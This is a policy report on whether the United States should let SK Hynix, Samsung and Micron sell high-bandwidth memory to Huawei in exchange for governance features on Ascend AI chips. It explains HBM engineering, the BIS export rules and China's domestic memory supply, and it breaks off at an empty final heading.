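# Trading access to high-bandwidth memory for governance features on Chinese AI chips

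## What high-bandwidth memory is and what the exchange would involve

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of thin memory chips that sits beside a processor and passes data to it very fast. The South Korean company SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, after working on it with the American chip designer AMD. It was first used in 2015, in a graphics processor for video games, and every major maker of AI chips now relies on it. Three companies produce nearly all the world's supply. Since December 2024, the United States has barred them from selling it to China, whose own memory makers cannot yet produce it in volume.

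Chinese AI chips, especially Huawei's Ascend line, are short of HBM. The US government could therefore allow some exports despite its ban in return for governance features, which are functions built into or attached to a chip that let an outside party verify or limit some aspect of its use. Whether this would be a good trade depends heavily on engineering, starting with where the memory sits in a chip and how having too little of it affects a processor.

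### How an AI chip is put together

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a package containing several pieces of silicon called dies. The compute dies do the arithmetic. A single one can't be larger than roughly 850 mm², so designers place several side by side. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large compute dies with eight stacks of HBM. Huawei's Ascend 950 has two compute dies of about 400 mm² each, down from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C of 2025. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because larger dies are more likely to contain defects, and its Chinese manufacturer's process is less mature than the Taiwanese process used to make many of the 910C's dies.

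The compute dies and the memory stacks sit together on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon whose only circuitry is dense copper wiring. The interposer links processor and memory through thousands of very short wires, far more than a circuit board has room for.

Compute dies and HBM are made in different factories, often in different countries, and are joined only at final packaging, so a government can ban the memory without banning the processor. The December 2024 memory ban covers only loose HBM, which is sold as separate stacks, and not packaged HBM, which is already mounted with a processor in a finished chip.

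Packaging can also waste expensive parts, since one bad joint can ruin working compute dies and memory together. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's packages work, while AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* (2026) assumes 70%. The same article puts memory at half the production cost of an AI chip.

### Inside a stack

Each memory layer in a stack is a die of DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), the working memory of phones and computers. Current standards allow four to sixteen of these layers. Tiny vertical connections called through-silicon vias carry data and power through them. The base die at the bottom of the stack connects the memory layers to the processor.

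The base die is a logic chip, and it is becoming more sophisticated. Samsung makes the base die of its newest stacks on its own 4-nanometre process, and Nvidia is developing custom base dies that handle some of the memory control now done on the compute die. Because the base die comes as part of the stack, an Ascend chip with foreign HBM would contain a logic chip that Huawei did not make.

Stacking is hard to do well. Even SK Hynix, the market leader, reportedly has a yield of only about 65% for HBM4, counting losses at every stage from wafer to final test, according to 조 in *SK하이닉스 HBM4 수율 60%대 향상…삼성 추격에 생산 효율 높인다*.

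Two numbers describe each generation of HBM. Capacity is how much data a stack holds, and bandwidth is how much it can deliver per second. Bandwidth equals the number of data wires multiplied by the speed of each. An HBM3 stack has 1,024 data wires that each carry 6.4 gigabits per second, which gives 819 gigabytes per second (GB/s) at eight bits to the byte.

| Generation | Speed per wire | Bandwidth per stack | Capacity per stack |
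|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2E | a little over 3.2 Gb/s | a little over 410 GB/s | 16 GB in the Samsung stacks that China stockpiled |
| HBM3 | 6.4 Gb/s | 819 GB/s | 24 GB in common products; the standard allows 64 GB |
| HBM3E | up to 9.6 Gb/s | up to about 1,230 GB/s | 24 GB with 8 layers, 36 GB with 12 |
| HBM4 | 8 Gb/s in the standard | 2,048 GB/s | up to 64 GB |

The HBM3 row uses the standard's figures, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *HBM3 Spec Reaches 819 GBps of Bandwidth and 64GB of Capacity*. HotHardware's *HBM3 Specification Leaves HBM2E In The Dust With 819GB/s Of Bandwidth* gives 410 GB/s for plain HBM2 and slightly more for HBM2E. As a rough check, the 910C's eight stacks of HBM2E deliver about 3.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), or 400 GB/s a stack. The HBM4 figures come from JEDEC, the industry's standards body, which doubled the number of wires to 2,048. Products already exceed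 that standard. Samsung's HBM4, for example, runs at 11.7 Gb/s per wire, or about 3 TB/s per stack, according to 박 (2026), in *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*.

HBM gets its high bandwidth more from the number of wires connecting it to the processor than from the speed of each wire. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones, is easier to make, and the best Chinese version runs at about 10.7 Gb/s per wire, faster than HBM3E. But LPDDR connects to the processor through far fewer wires, so a chip that uses it gets much less data per second.

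### Why a processor runs out of data

Processors have sped up faster than the memory that supplies them with data. The computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee named this problem the "memory wall" in 1994, and it has grown since.

The Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's current chip with the faster memory, is rated to perform 1,000 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its memory delivers 4 trillion bytes per second, so the compute dies will be idle part of the time unless a task involves at least 250 operations for each byte read.

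Suppose the chip is generating text with a model of 80 billion weights (the numbers a model learns in training), stored at one byte each. To produce the next token, a word or piece of a word, for a single user, the chip must read all 80 billion bytes, which takes 20 milliseconds. It then does one multiplication and one addition per weight. Those 160 billion operations take 0.16 milliseconds, so the compute dies are busy less than 1% of the time. Doubling the memory bandwidth would nearly double the output, while doubling the speed of the compute dies would gain almost nothing.

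Commercial services do much better than this because they answer many users at once, and one pass over the weights can serve them all. With the same numbers, about 125 simultaneous users would keep the compute dies fully busy. But the chip also keeps a separate running record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and has to reread it for every new token. That reading grows with the number of users, so batching them together eases the bottleneck without removing it.

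When a chip reads a prompt, it can process all the words together. For a 4,000-token prompt, it reads the weights once, which again takes 20 milliseconds, and then does 640 milliseconds of arithmetic, so the compute dies limit its speed. Engineers call this stage prefill and the word-by-word stage decode. A chip with slow memory is tolerable at prefill but poor at decode.

Training looks more like prefill, because the chip processes long passages in parallel and does a lot of arithmetic each time it reads the weights. It still needs plenty of fast memory to store intermediate results and read them back when calculating how to adjust the weights. According to Epoch AI, exchanging data between chips also causes idle time in training runs across tens of thousands of chips, and better memory inside each chip would not fix this.

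Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) gives a different account, in which hardware for running finished models can make do with LPDDR, while training-class chips such as the Ascend still need HBM. The two accounts can largely be reconciled. LPDDR is enough to run a model for a few users at modest speed, but decode becomes demanding when serving very many users quickly. A large Chinese AI company would most want HBM for that job.

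Huawei's designs support this. It sells two versions of the Ascend 950 with the same compute dies. The 950DT reads memory at 4 TB/s. The 950PR, which Huawei intends for prefill, reads at 1.6 TB/s and would need 50 milliseconds per token in the example above instead of 20. Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as HBM of its own design. Epoch AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, partly because its bandwidth is low and partly because, in a purported photograph, the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM.

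### Who makes the parts

Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, account for 97% of the silicon wafers that go into HBM, by AI Frontiers' count. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix's share of HBM revenue at 50% in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung's at 33% and Micron's at 18% (the total exceeds 100% because of rounding). A year earlier SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

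Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. 권 (2026) reported in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* that the investment bank Bernstein, working from Korean export statistics, estimated third-quarter HBM sales at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix. Samsung itself claimed only to have brought its share of HBM roughly level with its share of the whole DRAM market, which The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts at 38%. 조 reported in November that people in the industry still expected SK Hynix to stay in front. For the exchange, which company leads matters less than the fact that Korean companies make more than four fifths of the HBM that Washington would be trading.

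Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, develops the Ascend chips. SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, makes their compute dies on a process with about half the transistor density of the best one Nvidia can buy in Taiwan. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and main hope for domestic HBM. It took 9% of the world's DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026, but so far it has made HBM only in small quantities.

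### Counting computing power

Chips differ so much that a bare count of them means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), a measure of computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips, a model that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's method is to take the number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, without shortcuts for skipping zeros, and divide by the H100's 1,979 trillion. The Ascend 950DT comes out at about 0.5 H100e. (The older 910C cannot work with 8-bit numbers in this format, so Epoch AI compares the two chips on 16-bit numbers instead.)

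The H100e measure does not account for memory. The 950PR and the 950DT have identical compute dies and both count as about 0.5 H100e, although one has two and a half times the memory bandwidth of the other. If imported HBM merely replaced slower memory in chips Huawei would have built anyway, those chips would generate text much faster, but China's total in H100e would not change. The total would rise only if the memory let Huawei finish chips it could not otherwise make. Epoch AI partly makes up for the omission of memory by also comparing chips on bandwidth. It says the real performance of Ascend chips probably falls short of their specifications, because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's.

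### The exchange

In the exchange, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, would permit SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron to sell agreed quantities of loose HBM to Huawei, or to the firms that package its chips. Huawei, with Beijing's consent, would equip Ascend chips with governance features and let the American side, or an inspector acceptable to both, use them to check agreed facts, such as where the chips are. These features would probably include attestation, a cryptographically signed statement of a chip's identity or state. China would get more and better AI chips than it can build with its own memory. The United States would get information about those chips that it cannot reliably obtain today, but would strengthen a rival's computing power. Whether the exchange is worth making depends on three questions. The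 first is how much China needs the memory, because Washington has little to offer if CXMT can soon fill the gap. The second is how much computing power the memory would add. The third, and probably the hardest, is whether anyone outside China could trust a feature on a chip that Huawei designs, SMIC manufactures and a Chinese company operates.

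## What the December 2024 controls prohibit and how they could be relaxed

The ban on selling HBM to China comes from one regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). It took effect on 2 December 2024, and memory makers had until 31 December to comply. BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which has legal force while the agency collects comments. In the preamble, BIS explained that China's own AI chips relied on imported HBM and that restricting the supply would slow China's efforts to make such chips.

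### Which memory is controlled

BIS keeps a numbered list of goods that need an export licence for some destinations. Entry 3A090 already covered advanced AI chips, and the 2024 rule added a paragraph for HBM, 3A090.c. It applies to any memory with a "memory bandwidth density" (the stack's bandwidth divided by the area it occupies) above 2 GB/s per square millimetre.

BIS did not publish the dimensions of real stacks. Assuming a footprint of about 110 mm² (10 mm by 11 mm) for both generations, the sums are:

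- HBM2E: 410 GB/s ÷ 110 mm² ≈ 3.7 GB/s per mm²
- HBM3: 819 GB/s ÷ 110 mm² ≈ 7.4 GB/s per mm²

HBM2E and HBM3 stacks are both well over the limit, and an error of a few millimetres in the footprint would not change that. To fall outside the control, an HBM2E stack would have to cover 205 mm² and an HBM3 stack about 410 mm², slightly more than a compute die in the Ascend 950. According to BIS, every HBM stack in production at the time exceeded the threshold, while consumer-grade memory generally had much lower bandwidth.

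BIS set the limit on bandwidth density because, under a limit on bandwidth per stack, a supplier could have sold more small stacks, each slow enough to be legal. The test also doesn't depend on JEDEC's standards, so a non-standard design with the same density needs a licence too.

### Loose and packaged HBM

Paragraph 3A090.c does not apply to a chip that combines HBM with a processor if processing is the chip's dominant function. Other paragraphs of the same entry control those chips by a measure of computing power called total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence for China, as do some weaker chips with high computing power for their area. The Ascend 950DT performs 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a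 TPP of at least 8,000. The Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

Packaged HBM can therefore go to China without a licence if its processor is weak enough. With a stronger processor, the licence depends on that processor. To stop exporters from disguising loose HBM as a chip, BIS still applies 3A090.c to memory permanently attached to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface. The distinction between memory and processors may get harder to draw as memory makers move more functions into the base die, since a stack with a capable base die is partly a processor.

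The distinction between packaged HBM and loose stacks matters for the exchange because they help different companies. A Chinese cloud company that buys packaged HBM gets a foreign processor with it, and Huawei and SMIC gain nothing directly. Huawei would put loose stacks next to its own compute dies, easing a shortage in China's domestic chip industry. The American side would also have no say over the design of Huawei's processor, where most governance features would have to go.

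The United States has already relaxed its policy on some HBM sold inside finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved certain chips for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, including Nvidia's H200, which contains HBM. The change covered only finished chips, so a licence to sell an H200 does not permit selling the same memory separately.

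### Who can get a licence

A seller needs a licence to send controlled HBM to Macau or to any country in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS presumes it will approve applications for buyers whose headquarters and ultimate parent company are outside those places, such as a European electronics firm with a factory in Shenzhen, and presumes it will deny all others. The licence requirement also covers deliveries to Chinese-headquartered buyers in other countries, such as Malaysia.

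There is an exception for less dense memory, which lets a seller ship without applying. The density must be below 3.3 GB/s per mm². On the 110 mm² footprint assumed above, that means less than about 363 GB/s per stack, so HBM2E at its full speed misses the cut by a small margin and HBM3 by a wide one. The other conditions are strict:

- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or a close ally (BIS's Country Group A:5, which includes South Korea), and its ultimate parent can't be in Macau or a D:5 country.
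- It must sell directly to the company that designed the finished chip and ship directly to the packaging site. Sales to distributors are out.
- If the packaging site does not belong to a US or allied company, the finished chips must come back to the seller, who checks that the number of stacks returned matches the number sent.
- A gap of more than 1% halts further business with that designer or packaging site until the seller resolves it. If it can't, it must report to BIS within 60 days of finding the gap.
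- The finished chip must normally fall below the computing thresholds in 3A090.

The last condition alone rules out the Ascend 950, whatever memory it carries. But the exception is a useful precedent because BIS has already written rules for counting individual stacks in and out of a Chinese packaging plant. BIS expected only about ten discrepancy reports a year.

### How an American rule covers Korean memory

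US export rules apply to HBM made in South Korea through the foreign direct product rule, which covers some goods made entirely abroad. A foreign-made stack comes under US jurisdiction if it is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if the factory that made it, or a major piece of equipment in that factory, is a product of specified American technology.

The second test is very hard for a memory maker to avoid. In the same rule, BIS concluded from supply-chain data that American tools were so widespread in chip factories that exporters should treat any integrated circuit as a warning sign that US rules apply. That guidance covers the chips inside chipmaking equipment, but memory factories buy from the same equipment suppliers.

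BIS gave allies more freedom over equipment than over memory. It exempted certain foreign-made chipmaking tools shipped from 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, and offered the same treatment to countries that adopt equivalent controls. South Korea is not among the 33. The HBM rules have no such exemption for any country, so South Korea could not take over the licensing of Korean memory by passing a matching law.

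A separate rule applies to Huawei, which has been on the Entity List since 2019. Foreign organisations on this BIS list can receive US-controlled goods only under licence. Huawei's entry carries a footnote that triggers a foreign direct product rule, which covers a wider range of goods than 3A090. A Korean shipment of HBM to Huawei would therefore need a licence under both rules, and would still need one if BIS deleted 3A090.c.

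### Equipment controls and CXMT

The 2024 rule also restricts some of the machines that a Chinese company would need to make its own HBM. BIS added etching tools that cut the holes for through-silicon vias and tools that later expose the ends of those vias from the back of the wafer. The control on hole-cutting tools covers those that can cut holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 microns a minute, with depth varying by no more than 2% across the wafer. This control doesn't cover tools that fall short of any of these figures, although BIS chose the speed and uniformity figures because high-volume manufacturing depends on them.

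BIS also redefined advanced DRAM. The old definition covered DRAM with circuit features of 18 nanometres or less, so a company could stack older dies into HBM without meeting it. The December 2024 definition covers any DRAM with more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre of footprint, counting all the layers in a stack. A 16 GB HBM2E stack holds 128 gigabits, or about 1.2 gigabits per mm² on the assumed footprint, which is about four times the limit. A Chinese factory that makes even this older generation therefore counts as an advanced facility, and foreign suppliers need licences to support its production with US-controlled goods.

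BIS left CXMT off the Entity List in December 2024, so these controls apply to the company because of what it makes. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration could add CXMT and other Chinese chipmakers* relayed a Financial Times report that BIS had drafted a list of additions that included CXMT. After Presidents Trump and Xi reached a truce in October 2025, Commerce paused its export-control actions affecting China, according to Koren's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008*, and suspended for a year a rule that had extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones.

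A 2026 news story republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC said Commerce had considered listing CXMT more than a year earlier, which suggests the company was still unlisted. Its status at the end of 2026 is less certain because PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026) includes a notice of new licence requirements for a group of unnamed companies from 23 November.

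CXMT is on a different list, the Pentagon's Section 1260H list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The Pentagon added it in January 2025 and kept it there in June 2026, and CXMT has since sued to be removed, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). The 1260H list mainly affects American defence procurement, where TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) notes that a purchasing ban took effect on 30 June. Unlike an Entity List entry, it does not require an equipment maker to get a licence before selling to CXMT.

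### The November 2026 rule

BIS's newest rule on AI chips, in effect since 19 November 2026, does not cover loose HBM. According to National Law Review (2026), it applies to everything in entry 3A090 except 3A090.c, the paragraph for HBM. The rule deals mainly with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the centre gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP, about 760 H100s.

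The November rule could still affect the exchange if Washington, to avoid handing over loose memory stacks, had a trusted packaging company outside China mount them on Huawei's compute dies. Under the rule, a packaging company anywhere needs a licence to transfer certain advanced chips if BIS has not approved or authorised their designer. Huawei would be very unlikely to qualify, so this arrangement would need its own licence.

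The law firm Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), dated 1 December, lists the rule's significant changes, and none concerns loose HBM, which suggests that the 2024 ban is still in force. A small part of the 2024 rule is due to expire on 31 December 2026. It is a temporary general licence that lets companies from outside China assemble and test HBM there for customers elsewhere.

### Ways to relax the ban

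The narrowest option is to grant individual licences, which needs no change in the rules. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron would apply to sell a stated number of stacks to a named buyer, and BIS would decide after consulting the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Officials would start from a presumption of denial but could still approve the sale. One licence could cover both 3A090.c and the Entity List restrictions on Huawei, and BIS could attach conditions on quantity, packaging site and reporting. If BIS expected many applications, it could first publish a rule replacing the presumption with case-by-case review, as it did for the H200.

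BIS can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, so this is also the fastest option to reverse. BIS cannot recall stacks that have already arrived under any of the four options, but small shipments would limit the loss.

Congress does not vote on export licences. Applications are confidential by law, so members might learn the details only if a committee asked for them. The South Korean government has no formal say either, but it would care who got the licences, because BIS could approve Micron and refuse the Korean companies.

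BIS could write a new exception allowing any eligible memory maker to sell HBM for use in chips with agreed governance features, reusing the stack-counting provisions of the existing exception. Ordinary licence exceptions do not apply to companies on the Entity List, but BIS could follow the model of the 2024 rule, which created an exception for listed chip factories that do not make advanced chips. That exception covers only companies whose Entity List entries refer to it, and at the time one company qualified. Suppliers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report each installation of equipment within 30 days and confirm every year that the factory is not using it for advanced chips.

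For Huawei, BIS would have to amend the company's Entity List entry in the same way. This is harder than issuing a licence, because the committee of government departments that runs the list must agree unanimously to soften an entry. BIS would also have to publish one rule to create the exception and another to end it.

BIS can change such rules quickly because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets it skip the notice and comment period that most federal agencies must go through. In the 2024 rule, BIS allowed goods already in transit on 6 January 2025 to arrive by 3 February, so the last lawful deliveries under the old rules came about two months after the announcement. A similar grace period after an exception ended would give buyers time to rush in orders, as Chinese companies did before the original ban.

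Congress could pass a joint resolution to overturn the exception, but the president could veto it. South Korea's cooperation would be useful in practice because its customs records would help BIS check how many stacks had left the country.

BIS could raise the limit on memory bandwidth density, now 2 GB/s per mm², by amending one number. A limit of 4 would remove the control on HBM2E but keep it on HBM3. A limit of 8 would remove it on HBM3 as well, but HBM3E, at around 11, would still need a licence. This option is appealing because Washington could choose which generations to allow while keeping the newest memory from China.

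Raising the limit would be a poor fit for the exchange. Every buyer in China that is not on the Entity List could purchase the freed memory in any quantity, with or without governance features, while Huawei would still need a licence. Exporters would no longer apply for licences or report on their shipments, so BIS could restore the old limit within days but would not know how much memory China had bought in the meantime. Congress would have the same power to overturn the change as it would a licence exception. Korean-made HBM below the new limit would be subject to South Korea's own export laws, which would give Seoul more control than it has now.

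**Full removal.** Deleting 3A090.c would take the same kind of rule and could formally be reversed just as quickly. In practice, reversal would probably be slower, because memory makers might by then have signed long contracts with Chinese customers and would lobby to keep them. Huawei, the main Chinese AI chip designer, would still be on the Entity List and would need a licence or a change to its entry before it could buy any HBM.

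BIS would also have to contradict its own findings. The 2018 act sets a policy of restricting exports that would contribute significantly to another country's military potential to the detriment of US security, and in 2024 BIS justified the HBM control partly on those grounds. A court challenge would be difficult because the act exempts BIS's decisions from most judicial review. Congress would be a more serious obstacle because it could write the HBM ban into law and limit BIS's discretion over licensing. To do so, it would need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto.

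## Where China gets its high-bandwidth memory, and how fast domestic supply is growing

Chinese AI chip designers use HBM they bought before the December 2024 ban, smuggled HBM, the small amount that Chinese factories make, and slower memory that isn't HBM. The longer these sources last and the faster Chinese production grows, the less Beijing would concede in exchange for legal imports.

Epoch AI has estimated how many Ascend chips each source of high-bandwidth memory could support in 2026. Its median total is 1.5 million, and the Wall Street Journal reports that Huawei expects to ship the same number.

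| Memory source | Ascend chip | Units in 2026 (Epoch AI's median estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM2E | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller chipmaker in Wuhan | 950DT | 240,000 |
| Smuggled HBM | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of these chips carry no HBM, about a third carry foreign HBM, and only 16% carry Chinese HBM. Some rows are much more reliable than others. The 950PR figure comes from a reported Huawei shipping plan, while the smuggling figure is little better than a guess.

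### The stockpile

Chinese companies bought about 13 million foreign stacks before the ban took hold. According to AI Frontiers, Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million from Samsung during the nine months when Washington was signalling that controls were coming, and Chinese buyers bought another 7 million in the month between the rule's announcement and its compliance date. The 7 million were probably worth over $1 billion, or around $150 a stack.

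AI Frontiers says the whole stockpile was enough for about 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs. That figure is 13 million stacks divided by eight per chip, which assumes no failures. At the article's 70% packaging yield, the stockpile would make about 1.1 million.

Epoch AI calculated how much was left at the start of 2026:

- It assumes that 80% of the 13 million stacks went to Huawei, which is 10.4 million.
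- In late 2024 and 2025 Huawei built about 300,000 of the older 910B, with four stacks each, and 610,000 of the 910C, with eight. If 80% of packages worked, this took 7.6 million stacks.
- The remaining 2.8 million stacks, with the same losses, are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs.

The remainder is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is sensitive to the assumptions. If only 70% of Huawei's packages worked, the earlier chips would have used 8.7 million stacks, and the rest would be enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs. The table shows 430,000 instead of 280,000 because Epoch AI also assumes that smuggled memory went into 910Cs in 2025, which saved about 150,000 chips' worth of old stacks for 2026.

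Epoch AI expects China's stockpile of foreign memory to run out during 2026. A late-November Bloomberg report, cited in Sky News Arabia's *هواوي تكشف عن شريحة ذاكرة جديدة لمنافسة عمالقة الـ AI*, also described it as shrinking.

More HBM2E, which made up most of the stockpile, would be of limited use to Huawei. The 950DT has four memory sites that each need a 24 GB stack, and the stockpiled HBM2E stacks were mostly 16 GB. Four HBM2E stacks would also deliver only about 1.6 TB/s, compared with the chip's rated 4 TB/s. If the US allowed exports of only HBM2E, Huawei could use it to keep building 910Cs, but it reportedly got many of that chip's compute dies from Taiwan by circumventing US controls. To be valuable to Huawei, an offer would probably have to include HBM3 or HBM3E.

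### Smuggled memory

Nobody has a reliable count of the HBM that has entered China illegally since the ban. Epoch AI estimated the volume from unusual jumps in the revenue of two distributors suspected of selling restricted memory, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte and that 80% of the memory went to Huawei. It calls the result highly speculative and says to treat it as a scenario. Its figures imply that Huawei received about two and a half times as much smuggled memory in 2025 as in 2026 (150,000 chips at 128 GB each, against 80,000 at 96 GB).

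The assumed price looks low for late 2026. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information that a Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If the unit is a 24 GB stack, that is about $167 per gigabyte, or eleven times Epoch AI's assumption. Distributors near the start of the chain receive less than the last buyer pays, and prices were lower for much of the period, so the right figure is somewhere between the two. Even at three times Epoch AI's price, the same revenue would represent a third as much memory, and the estimate would fall from 80,000 chips to about 27,000.

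According to the same report, Huawei has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will mostly use Samsung and SK Hynix memory. If the report is right, Huawei doesn't expect Chinese factories to make enough fast memory for the 960 generation, due in 2027. The report relies heavily on anonymous sources, and Stan's publication did not verify it.

### LPDDR and Huawei's own-brand memory

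Huawei puts its own brand on the memory in the Ascend 950 series. According to *华为定制HBM方案曝光* (王, 2026), the 950PR uses HiBL 1.0 and the 950DT uses HiZQ 2.0, and Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, announced both types of memory in September 2025. Huawei owns no memory factory and has not disclosed who makes either one. AI Frontiers suggested that CXMT, or Huawei itself with partners, might make most of the memory.

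Epoch AI infers that HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR than to HBM. If so, CXMT is a plausible supplier, because by early 2026 it was making enough LPDDR for several hundred thousand 950PRs. Epoch AI also thinks CXMT may have designed a custom memory for Huawei, since a chip with one memory supplier has little need for an industry-standard interface.

Ordinary memory is also a better business than HBM for CXMT. According to *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, a wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns higher margins. The 950PR therefore lets Huawei sell many chips without foreign memory, as long as customers accept 40% of the 950DT's bandwidth.

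Huawei's published plans to 2029 include no other chip of this kind, though Epoch AI notes that a severe enough shortage could change those plans. New algorithms that move less data would also make LPDDR more useful. These algorithms would help Nvidia too, but they would reduce what Huawei was willing to give up in exchange for HBM.

HiZQ 2.0 is harder to source. Reaching 4 TB/s with four stacks requires about 1,000 GB/s per stack, but a standard HBM3 stack delivers 819 GB/s. HiZQ 2.0's maker must therefore exceed the HBM3 standard or use a different interface. Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop custom HBM that does not follow the JEDEC standards and closes the bandwidth gap.

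Huawei is scheduled to present a paper on custom HBM at ISSCC, a major chip engineering conference, on 16 February 2027. According to the draft programme, the design has 4,096 data wires, twice as many as HBM4. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) describes it as having twice the data-pin density of the HBM that the Korean companies now mass-produce. 王 cautions that it is unclear whether the design is linked to the Ascend memory, and Sky News Arabia points out that companies often present theoretical designs at such conferences.

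The design would also be difficult to manufacture. Its five layers are whole wafers joined by hybrid bonding, which fuses copper pads directly instead of connecting them with tiny solder bumps. Because the wafers are bonded whole, the manufacturer can't pick out the good dies first, and one bad die can spoil a stack. If 90% of the dies on each wafer were good, 59% of the stacks would contain only good dies. At 70%, the share would fall to 17%.

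### Why HBM is hard to make

An HBM maker starts with DRAM dies that are larger than ordinary ones and must meet stricter performance requirements, so more of them fail. It cuts vias through the dies, fills the vias with copper, and grinds the wafers down to about 50 microns, roughly the thickness of a human hair. It then stacks and bonds the dies. Thin dies crack and warp, and heat and mechanical stress can break the connections between them.

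Front-end yield is the share of dies on a wafer that are good, and back-end yield is the share of stacks that survive assembly. For CXMT's eight-layer HBM3, Wang and colleagues assume a front-end yield of 35% and a back-end yield of 70%, for a combined yield of about 25%. At those rates, 350 of every 1,000 dies are good, enough for 43 stacks, of which 30 survive assembly. If nothing failed, 1,000 dies would make 125 stacks.

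Taller stacks lose more because every layer has to bond properly. If each does so with probability *q*, a stack of *N* layers survives with probability *q*^*N*. A 70% yield at eight layers implies a *q* of about 0.956, which gives:

| Layers | Back-end yield | Overall yield with 35% front-end yield |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70% | 25% |
| 12 | 59% | 20% |
| 16 | 49% | 17% |

These figures are probably optimistic for 12- and 16-layer stacks because they assume that each extra layer is no harder to bond than the last. But Wang and colleagues expect cracking, warping and heat problems to worsen as CXMT builds taller stacks.

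The market leaders have the same trouble making 12-layer stacks. SK Hynix told investors on its third-quarter earnings call that shorter stacks could get more finished units from the same factory capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI assumes that the 950DTs Huawei ships in 2026 are the 96 GB version, which has four eight-layer stacks, because the 144 GB version probably needs 12-layer stacks, which CXMT is less likely to be able to mass-produce.

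### How CXMT compares with its rivals

CXMT has plenty of DRAM wafer capacity but limited ability to turn it into HBM. Wang and colleagues expect it to process about 350,000 DRAM wafers a month by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 385,000, though well behind SK Hynix's 595,000 and Samsung's 720,000. Yet Micron took 18% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter, while HBM made up a negligible part of CXMT's sales.

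CXMT's newest product is HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a Reuters story from late October, puts the yield at 20–30%, compared with about 70% for SK Hynix. At those yields, CXMT needs roughly three wafers to match SK Hynix's output from one, even if both fit the same number of dies on a wafer. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3 than SK Hynix's HBM3E, and one source expected it to cost more than foreign equivalents.

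The yield range comes from two anonymous sources, and SK Hynix did not immediately comment on its own figure. But the range fits other evidence. Wang and colleagues had modelled a 25% yield for CXMT's HBM3 four months earlier, and 조 reported a yield of about 65% for SK Hynix's HBM4, which is harder to make than HBM3E.

SK Hynix began mass-producing HBM3E in 2024, and both it and Samsung have since moved on to HBM4. Samsung sent customers samples of the next generation, HBM4E, in May 2026, and SK Hynix did so in June, according to the Korean news site The Investor. The site also reports that people familiar with CXMT estimate the company is three to five years behind the leaders.

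Packaging may be less of a problem. CXMT works with Tongfu, a large Chinese packaging company, and Wang and colleagues note that export controls restrict packaging less than they restrict making the DRAM itself. CXMT is also building an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai for at least 17.1 billion yuan ($2.5 billion). Tom's Hardware expects the plant to be ready by the end of 2026, with a capacity of about 30,000 units a month. These units are probably wafers, because Wang and colleagues also expect CXMT to devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by then. If they were stacks, the plant would be tiny, with a capacity of only 360,000 stacks a year.

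### The conflicting reports of 2026

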